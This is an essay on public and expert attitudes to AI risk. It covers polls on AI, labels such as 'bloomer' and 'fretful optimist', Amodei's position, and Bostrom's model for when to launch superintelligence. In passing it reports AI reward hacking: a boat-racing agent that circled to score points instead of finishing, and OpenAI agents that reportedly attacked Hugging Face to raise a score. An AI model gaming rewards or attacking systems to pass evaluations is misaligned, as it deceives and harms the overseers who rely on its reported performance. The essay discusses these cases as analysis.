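The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, lets people avoid choosing a side on AI, which most opinion polls don't. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned, 10 percent were more excited and 38 percent felt both equally, compared with 37, 18 and 45 percent in 2021. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025, "equally" was the most common answer, with a median of 42 percent.

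Someone who says she is "equally concerned and excited" about AI may expect it to cure cancer and fear that it will take her job, or she may have no strong feelings about it. A 2025 study by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, distinguishes between these cases by measuring perceived risks and perceived benefits separately. It also sorts people rather than statements, which Field's correlations could not do.

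| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected a lot of both good and harm, while the largest group of the public had no clear profile. This suggests that many people who give middling answers in opinion polls have not made up their minds. Only a quarter of the public were sceptical, and hardly any were plainly positive. But the statistical method always sorts people into profiles, so the boundaries between them may be less sharp than they look in the table.

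Americans mostly agree about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The concern crossed party lines. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most thought the same about economic growth, so at least three in ten must consider both important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

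People who know little about the subject can also change their minds quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him, and then the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour.

Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and it moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. But among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine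 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Nobody asked them again a month later. Still, if an hour can change the views of nine out of 15 newcomers, a poll of such people on a particular day does not show that they belong to a settled camp.

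### Where the camps are

People who speak in public do fall into camps on extinction. Fridman's guests mostly took one side or the other, and their conclusions usually contradicted each other. They disagreed mainly about what AI will do and why, so evidence could still lead some of them to agree.

A few small groups of researchers, such as the safety researchers in Field's sample, have distinctive views, but most researchers seem to be spread out between them. Many expect good outcomes but also take very bad ones seriously. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone can check whether the responses behind the averages fall into two camps.

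A large majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and a small minority are mainly excited about it. Many people feel both ways or have not decided. A politician who assumed voters were evenly split between doomers and techno-optimists would greatly overestimate the number of techno-optimists. She would also misjudge the many worried voters who want medical advances from AI.

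## What are people between the camps called?

Several public figures have proposed names for people who, like many AI researchers, have both high hopes for AI and serious fears about it. "Apocaloptimist" describes a mood, "wise optimist" goes with a forecast that depends on what people do, and "bloomer" mostly describes a policy.

### Apocaloptimists

In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, the Canadian film-maker Daniel Roher describes an apocaloptimist as someone who refuses to choose between believing that AI will end the world and believing that it will save it. He calls the attitude "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was expecting his first child when he began asking experts what AI would do to the world. He and Charlie Tyrell turned the interviews into a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or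 How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026).

A person can feel both, whatever odds she gives, and Yudkowsky may well feel both. Roher adds that people have some say in how technology shapes their lives, and that the worst thing they can do is call themselves powerless. Netflix Junkie's *Daniel Roher’s “The AI Doc” Comes With a Warning of a World* quotes the directors' joint definition of an apocaloptimist as someone who "chooses to coordinate with others to build a future worth living in". A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence and an engineer at OpenAI could both say they are doing that.

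The sociologist Dana Fisher uses almost the same name for a more definite view. In The Creative Process' *Dana Fisher*, she calls herself an "apocalyptic optimist" about the climate. She thinks people can still save themselves, but only through a mass mobilisation that the suffering from climate shocks will drive. Governments could prove her wrong by solving the problem without such a movement, while it is hard to think of an event that would prove Roher wrong.

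### Optimism with a condition

Fisher's view is an example of what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism. Romer, who shared a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on ideas and growth, compares a complacent optimist to a child waiting for presents. A conditional optimist is like a child who wants a treehouse and thinks she can have one if she finds wood and nails and persuades her friends to help.

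Romer's complacent child expects good things to come, while the child who wants a treehouse thinks only that they are possible. The distinction is useful because it covers what the second child has to do, but it doesn't cover how likely she is to do it. She might think her friends are lazy and the treehouse will probably never be built. Two conditional optimists could agree about everything AI developers ought to do, yet one could put the chance of success at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent.

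Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped develop quantum computing, is a conditional optimist with a fairly dark view of where people are heading. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a personal crisis. After working on AI for several years, he came to doubt that he should have, and considered becoming an anti-AI activist or taking his book on neural networks offline. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

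Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives an example of how experts can miss a danger. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of its ingredients, would not react. It did, the blast reached 15 megatons, and the fallout killed people. Nielsen expects such surprises to become much more common if AI makes research ten or a hundred times faster.

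Nielsen calls any optimism that ignores threats like these "foolish". Wise optimists, he says, try to understand the danger and then build institutions and technologies to meet it. His model is fire safety, on which Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. They use safer materials, alarms and building codes instead of trying to invent a match that can't burn a house down. This approach is close to Buterin's d/acc, and Nielsen acknowledges that research can create new threats faster than institutions can change to provide society-wide defences.

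Nielsen also thinks that making AI obedient would not be enough, because an extremely powerful system that obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic is more worried about systems that don't obey. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the speech that provoked Sacks's charge of fear-mongering, Clark (2025) defines technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible. He defines optimists as people who think humans can build it, perhaps soon, a group that includes Yudkowsky.

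Clark says he is also optimistic about aligning AI, though "success isn't certain", and that he is "deeply afraid". One reason for his fear is an AI system that he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described in 2016. They had trained it to race a boat in a video game, but it learned to score more by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same target again and again. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model rewarded for seeming helpful.

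Clark calls his fear "appropriate", which is a claim that it fits the evidence, and people can check that claim. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a higher score behaved much like the boat, with far more serious consequences. In the speech, Clark asked for transparency rather than a slowdown. He urged people who worry about jobs to force AI companies to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned systems to force the companies to publish what they know.

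### Bloomers and the other three groups

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, calls himself a "bloomer". In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato (2025) sort people who argue about AI into four groups. Hoffman described the same groups at the Council on Foreign Relations that January but defined them differently (CFR, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, 2025).

| Group | In *Superagency* | In Hoffman's talk at CFR |
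|---|---|---|
| Doomers | In the worst case, a misaligned superintelligence might destroy humanity | People should do everything possible to stop AI |
| Gloomers | Talk of doom distracts people from nearer harms, such as job losses and bias | AI is inevitable, and it will turn out badly |
| Zoomers | The gains will greatly exceed the risks | Build as much as possible, as fast as possible |
| Bloomers | AI can speed up human progress if people develop it with care | Speed up, but be smart about the risks |

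The differences matter most for the doomers. The book counts anyone who admits that a superintelligence might kill everybody as a doomer, which includes Amodei and a large share of AI researchers, while the talk's definition leaves Amodei out. Hoffman told his audience that he wasn't calling anyone names, because doomers use the word for themselves. Some do, but many people given the name object to it.

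The consultancy McKinsey used the four groups to classify American employees in *From doom to zoom in AI*. It reported that gloomers and bloomers make up similar shares of the workforce and that doomers are a clear minority.

Bloomers want to move fast. Hoffman expects every smartphone to have a medical assistant that is better than an average family doctor and costs less than $5 an hour to run. He says the suffering until it arrives is "all on us", which is Andreessen's argument in gentler words. But he praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to test their most powerful models for dangers. He is also wary of releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone could then adapt the model to give advice on making anthrax.

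For most other risks, Hoffman thinks regulators should watch what AI does before they write most of the rules, just as they required seat belts only after people had driven cars for decades. This works for harms that happen one at a time, as car crashes do. He does want protection in advance against attacks by terrorists and rogue states. He does not treat losing control of superintelligence in the same way, and he doubts that superintelligence will necessarily arrive. Someone who wanted the same protection against loss of control could accept his reasoning about seat belts and still favor a much stricter policy.

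### Two optimists who disagree about nearly everything

Hoffman and Nielsen both call themselves optimists. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025), Hoffman recommends a "curious and mostly optimistic" attitude to new technology over a fearful one. He expects a painful transition followed by a much better world, as happened with the printing press and the car. Nielsen describes his own doubts as sometimes "gut-wrenching", and thinks people will probably find a recipe for ruin unless they change how they organise science.

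They also disagree about whether people can decide not to build something. The book's introduction, which Hoffman and Beato published separately as *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, says that "if a technology can be created, humans will create it". It concludes that prohibition is futile and that the best way to prevent a bad future is to steer towards a better one. Nielsen answers that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them. He thinks it matters which ones they pursue, and that the only protection against the most dangerous ones may be to leave a branch of science alone.

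As far as anyone knows, nobody has built the cobalt bomb that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950, which he thought could make the Earth uninhabitable. That counts against Hoffman's general claim. But hardly anyone would gain from a cobalt bomb, while thousands of people are getting rich from AI, so Hoffman may be right about AI, which is what he and Nielsen are discussing.

### Dario Amodei

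Amodei has not adopted any of these names, though several would fit him. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and so defeat most diseases. In 2025 he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mostly about dangers, including biological weapons and dictatorships that AI makes impossible to overthrow. He also warns there against "doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way.

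In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei claimed that Anthropic often explains the benefits of AI better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. He said he feels obliged to warn people about what could go wrong because the world could be so good if everything goes right. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a catastrophe that destroys a wonderful future is worse than one that destroys a mediocre one. But delaying a wonderful future is also worse than delaying a mediocre one, so Amodei still needs an estimate of how much caution would lower the risk, which is what Anna and Clara disagreed about.

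Dario Amodei has a personal reason to care about delay. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half of its patients. Within four years, a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95 percent of cases. Amodei told the story to Alex Kantrowitz for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, and said he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

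The story is good evidence that Amodei understands the harm delay can do, but it does not show that he would never accept that harm. Fourteen months later he publicly called for slower development, and by then half of the description that had angered him was accurate. He may not have changed his mind about much. In 2025 he had said that he was speaking more forcefully as AI systems became more powerful, and someone who opposes slowing down while the danger is distant can support it once the danger is close.

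Some critics think Amodei is protecting his business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he has always wanted a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. An Nvidia spokesperson answered that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" was not a race to the top. Nvidia also had a stake in the dispute, because Amodei wanted tighter controls on selling its chips to China.

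Amodei does not appear to have said what Huang attributed to him. A fairer complaint would be about the effect of the rules Amodei supports. Anyone can test that effect for a particular law by asking what it would cost a small competitor to comply.

Other critics ask why Amodei is building AI if it might kill everyone. He answers that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company at the front can study the most dangerous models and pressure its rivals to behave better. There is some evidence for the claim about rivals. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year.

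The rest of the industry also puts pressure on Anthropic, which once tried to stay below 150 employees. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Kantrowitz that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, and that "now it's a normal company". Replying to Amodei's criticisms, an OpenAI spokesperson said that its decisions about funding and releasing models had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". If Anthropic has to raise money and release models like everyone else to stay at the front, its being there also speeds up the race.

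It also makes the founders rich. Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly. The company's list of risks for investors included the end of humanity. Lawyers put nearly everything on such lists, so this is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, but he had been giving similar warnings for years.

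Amodei thinks that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should keep building it. Many people with nothing to gain agree with the first judgement. The second has made him a billionaire many times over, so his money is a stronger reason to doubt that one, and he ought to have to defend it in more detail.

### Is the middle evasive?

Several reviewers of *The AI Doc* thought Roher had avoided the question. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) summed up the film's lesson as "both sides have problems and we all just have to do our best". The reviewer also complained that Roher hardly engaged with the financial interests of the chief executives who reassured him. Screen Daily's reviewer thought the film lacked "any real perspective".

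In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the more serious charge that the film treats two sides as equally credible when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. She also says it presents the activist Tristan Harris as standing between the doomers and the accelerationists. Before taking Harris for a neutral guide, viewers should have known that his organisation had accepted $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people who share that concern.

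Weiss-Blatt is less convincing about the evidence. She introduces Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is true but has no bearing on his argument. More than a third of surveyed AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or higher, so a film-maker who takes the danger seriously isn't giving time to a fringe view. She also contrasts Harris's emotion on hearing about Roher's father's cancer with his 2023 remark that he would not have accepted an AI cure for his mother if the world would end a year later. The two are consistent, since nearly anyone who wanted a cure for cancer would refuse it on that condition.

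Nielsen, who holds an intermediate view himself, criticizes vague moderation as harshly as any of the reviewers. He says that talk of balancing risks and opportunities is often a platitude, "something to say to sound wise" before doing what one was going to do anyway. A simple test is to ask what the speaker would now do differently. Clark could answer that he wants companies to publish specific kinds of data, and Hoffman that he would keep some model weights private. Roher would have more trouble answering, though a film-maker who wants frightened parents to feel less helpless may not need to propose a policy.

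A different mistake is to assume that the truth lies halfway. Common Sense Media, which reviews films for families, describes Roher as looking for a middle ground "that might be closer to the truth". It might be, but he can't work out where the middle is from the two extremes alone. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent and another at 0.01 percent. The ordinary average is about 50 percent. But if Roher averaged them on a scale where each step is ten times the last, as people often do with very small risks, he would get about 1 percent, which would justify very different laws.

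A compromise policy can also fail by both camps' standards. A six-month pause would be far too short to make superintelligence safe if Yudkowsky is right, and would cause needless deaths if Andreessen is right. Being a compromise doesn't justify a short pause, though there may be good arguments for one, such as giving researchers time to finish a particular test.

Sometimes disagreement itself is a reason to move towards the middle. Philosophers such as David Christensen and Adam Elga have argued that if someone as well informed and careful as you reaches a different conclusion, you should become less confident in your own. But this applies only if the other person is about as reliable as you are. Producers and headline writers often pick the two most prominent people in a debate for being loud, so someone who settles halfway between them is basing her opinion on their choices.

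Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten has as much to defend as Yudkowsky and Soares, who have to defend each of their premises. If she thinks training would go right nine times out of ten, a critic can ask her why, and she can cite experiments or admit that she is guessing. But she has no evidence to offer if she chose one in ten because it sounded like a sensible number between zero and certainty.

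## What does Nick Bostrom mean by "fretful optimist"?

Bostrom uses "fretful optimist" to describe both his hopes and his fears about AI, not how likely he thinks either are to come true. He told Levy in a May 2026 WIRED interview that he was "very excited" about how much AI could improve human life, and that this was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong".

He had used nearly the same phrase seven years earlier. In a 2019 interview with IAI, *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, he was asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about machines more intelligent than people. "You could put me down as a frightened optimist," he said, adding that he resisted the "binary choice" between naive hope and naive despair. The same year he told Business Insider that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, as Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *The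 Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

In late 2023 Bostrom told Read, his interviewer at UnHerd, that never developing advanced AI would be "tragic", because every path to a really great future led through superintelligence. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI became so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it and a ban became permanent. He thought this unlikely, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance above 1 percent but probably below 10. It also suggests that Bostrom, as a philosopher, is too ready to think that a society's mistakes will be permanent.

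In 2025 Bostrom compared the human condition to a ball rolling along a thin beam. He told Coda Story that the ball will probably fall off, but "it's hard to predict in which direction". On one side is extinction or something comparably bad, and on the other "some form of utopian condition".

The image of a ball that could fall either way is not obviously optimistic. Bostrom does expect AI's benefits to far outweigh its harms for now, but he told Coda Story that the final stage was "more of an open question". He also said he didn't really trust anybody to manage it. In Danaher's terms, he claims only that good can prevail.

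Unlike a worried person who gives the same odds, Bostrom doesn't think people can keep the world as it is. Someone who thought they could might reasonably prefer the present world to a gamble on AI. Bostrom told Read that if people waited a thousand years to build AI, civilisation would probably not stay on track for that long. If he is right, holding off on AI is also a gamble, and people may as well try for the outcome they want.

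### Did he change his mind?

Levy called Bostrom's recent work "quite a leap" from his "dark musings", and Mindplex saw "a striking evolution in his thinking". This account of a change is much more convincing if it starts in 2014, with *Superintelligence*, than with his earlier writing.

In his 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if people develop advanced nanotechnology first, they have to survive that and then superintelligence, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect them from nanotechnology.

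Bostrom gave Read the same argument twenty years later, with synthetic biology as a third danger. If each of the three carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, people who face them one after another have a 73 percent chance of surviving. People who build AI first, and can rely on it to handle the other two, have a 90 percent chance. The argument assumes that building AI earlier does not make it more dangerous. Bostrom told Read that it was "more complicated than that", because people need time to prepare.

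Bostrom was also still defending transhumanism. He describes his 2005 paper "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" as a critique of writers who believed that enhancing people and extending their healthy lives would undermine human dignity.

*Superintelligence* was mostly about danger. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to want heavy regulation and perhaps to restrict advanced AI work to a small group of government-approved researchers. But many people who spread Bostrom's ideas also noticed the hope in them. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), an essay for general readers, opened with a quotation from Bostrom and was subtitled "Our Immortality or Extinction". Even The New Yorker's profile, for all its talk of doomsday, raised the question of whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". In the last sentence of his book, Bostrom looks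 forward to a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", by which he means the resources of the universe that our descendants could reach.

*Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people would find purpose if machines did all the work. Bostrom told Levy that the book starts from the assumption that "everything goes extremely well". Readers can therefore learn little from it about how likely that is, and someone could write both books without changing any of their probability estimates.

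His advice about speed has varied more. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an old question-and-answer session in which Bostrom was asked whether people should build an AI and replied "not any time soon". That is hard to reconcile with his "as soon as possible" in 2003, or with the paper he published in 2026.

He has also changed his mind about which message people most need to hear. When Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, he said "Yeah", but went on to explain that for decades perhaps 10,000 people had been building AI while "like five" thought about how to control it. Some readers took the "Yeah" as a recantation, although the imbalance he described is a reason for having given the warnings. He thought there was less need to add to them now that other people were worried too. By 2026, he told Levy, he was also "irked" by doomers who say that anyone who builds AI is going to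 kill them and their children.

The story of a doomer who became an optimist is therefore mostly wrong about what he expects and partly right about what he emphasises.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of a heart attack adds up. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

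His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone, L0 the years an average person has left without it, and L1 the years she would have if it succeeded. Launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people around that age die at a rate of roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent.

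Levy's introduction says that Bostrom thinks "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk, but this model accepts a very large one.

Nearly all of this depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says in its website version that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the version posted on a forum calls this "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, since nobody has yet shown that a 1,400-year life is possible.

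Unequal access matters less to this result than one might expect. Levy doubted that America would share AI's abundance with everyone, and Bostrom replied, "You might be right." Suppose only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. The average would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would have taken the risk without gaining any years, so a higher average wouldn't make the launch fair to them.

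### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people the longest expected lives, for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The rates are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a 50 percent risk down to 45 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
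|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come when research makes slow but not negligible progress. If it achieves nothing, there is usually no point in waiting, and if it works very quickly, the wait is soon over.

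To see where the figures come from, suppose that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. In the model, everyone has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of success by at least about 2.5 percent. When the risk is 50 percent, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, an improvement of a tenth. When the risk is 10 percent, a year raises it only from 90 to 91 percent, which is not enough. The gain from waiting equals the chance of dying when the risk is about 19 percent, which is the ideal time to launch in the model.

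The 2.5 percent annual death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom chose it because it gives the average person another 40 years of life, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are too young to be in much danger of dying soon. A short delay would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as in the model. With a realistic death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years, and the launch happens at a risk of about 7 percent.

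Bostrom tests several other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people care 3 percent less about each later year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero again, and if extra years matter less to people who already have many, it is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the same changes give delays between 6.7 and 11.3 years. He says these changes don't overturn the basic result, which seems fair when safety research is going well but less so when it is going slowly.

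### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The fuller model separates the years before someone builds AGI from the time after. Researchers can study only AGI's forerunners until it exists, but then they can test the real system before releasing it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" from this testing.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk that launching it would kill everyone falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, before progress slows again. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent today should pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, until progress slows. The pause would nearly halve the remaining risk, to about 20 percent.

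If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the first five years and then pause, because safety research goes much faster once the system exists. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is close to Clara's idea of saving the pause for when it would do the most good, though she did not want to hurry towards AGI.

He also considers tests that can reveal how dangerous a system is. In the same scenario, if people start out very unsure of the risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. A rule for responding to the test results would be better than a fixed launch date, but it helps only if developers are willing to delay when a system fails a test.

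Competition could make such a pause hard to arrange. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra safety work, because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he says that current leads are only a few months. In 2025 he told Coda Story that careful developers who needed a year or two for testing would lose their lead to a less careful one.

A pause of the optimal length in Bostrom's model would therefore probably need an agreement between companies or governments. He thinks America and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early and discrediting later ones, exempting the military, driving research into secret programmes, or becoming permanent. He says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and its motto is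 a poor guide for anyone who can speed up AGI but can't ensure a pause afterwards, because without the pause the danger would come sooner and the safety work meant to justify the hurry wouldn't get done.

### The people who would never be born

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. The model includes long lives and early deaths, but nothing worse than death. One forum commenter thought the most likely failures would leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Anyone who expects that should accept much less risk than the model justifies.

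In the interview, Levy raised the paper's most important omission. If AI kills everybody, he said, "there's no more people being born", whereas people who die in the ordinary way leave children and a civilisation behind. Bostrom answered that he had "obviously been very concerned with that", but that the paper was about what would be best for the existing population.

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. The main reason not to wait is then that something else might destroy humanity first, rather than that individuals die. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and research again cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent when only the living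 counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of danger and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

In a comment on the forum version, Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. That may be true of existing relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. He agreed that this wish needed a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" set aside.

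Another commenter compared the paper's ethics to those of a "sociopath", and complained that it states its conclusions too flatly given how much the argument leaves out. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom counts every living person's life equally in his model. The complaint about presentation is more reasonable. Bostrom writes in the abstract that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette" before he mentions whose interests he is considering. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

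Bostrom also wrote in the comments that he would not "all-things-considered endorse" the paper's moral stance. He sees it as one view in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which ethical theories have seats according to how plausible they are. The paper is therefore evidence of one consideration he takes seriously, not a statement of how much risk a fretful optimist should accept.

The result would change if people were willing to sacrifice even a little for future generations. One reader reran the timing model assuming they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, down from 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

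## What would fretful optimism ask of someone who cannot put odds on the future?

Bostrom's timing model requires a starting risk and a rate at which research lowers it. He calculates the best delay for many pairs of these numbers, and the results range from launching now to never launching. A reader who can't defend one pair over another still doesn't know what to do. Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of choice for about a century and have several rules for making it, but the rules lead to different decisions.

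### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are spread across a group of similar cases. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. Superintelligence is an extreme example, since we have no records of other civilisations building it from which to estimate the odds.

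Knight didn't think the distinction always affected what people do. He wrote that someone facing a single decision makes an estimate and "feels" towards it as she would towards any other probability.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg examined whether people treat known and unknown odds differently. His best-known example suggests that people avoid bets whose odds they don't know. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of odds supports both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

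Researchers now use the term "deep uncertainty" for more than missing odds. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable the important developments are, or how to value the results. The AI debate has all three problems. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about how quickly inventions change an economy, estimates of p(doom) run from almost nothing to near-certainty, and Anna and Ben could not agree on whom to count.

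Even careful forecasters in familiar fields can be wrong when uncertainty is deep. Several studies predicted how many passengers would use the Channel Tunnel, but most left out competition from cheap airlines. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not carried as many people as predicted. Robert Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He prefers plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures.

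### A belief, an attitude and a policy

"Fretful optimism" could mean a belief that wonderful and terrible outcomes are both real possibilities, an attitude of excitement mixed with worry, or a policy. Bostrom has stated the belief and the attitude. He has not said that the phrase commits anyone to a policy, and he doesn't fully endorse the moral stance of his timing paper. Any policy called fretful optimism is therefore a reconstruction, and someone else might arrive at a different one.

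The belief is fairly weak. Someone who thinks AI will most likely turn out like electricity can hold it, as long as she doesn't rule out either extreme. She can also hold firm views on some points. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. A person can be fairly sure that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI, but have no idea whether this will transform the world in three years or thirty.

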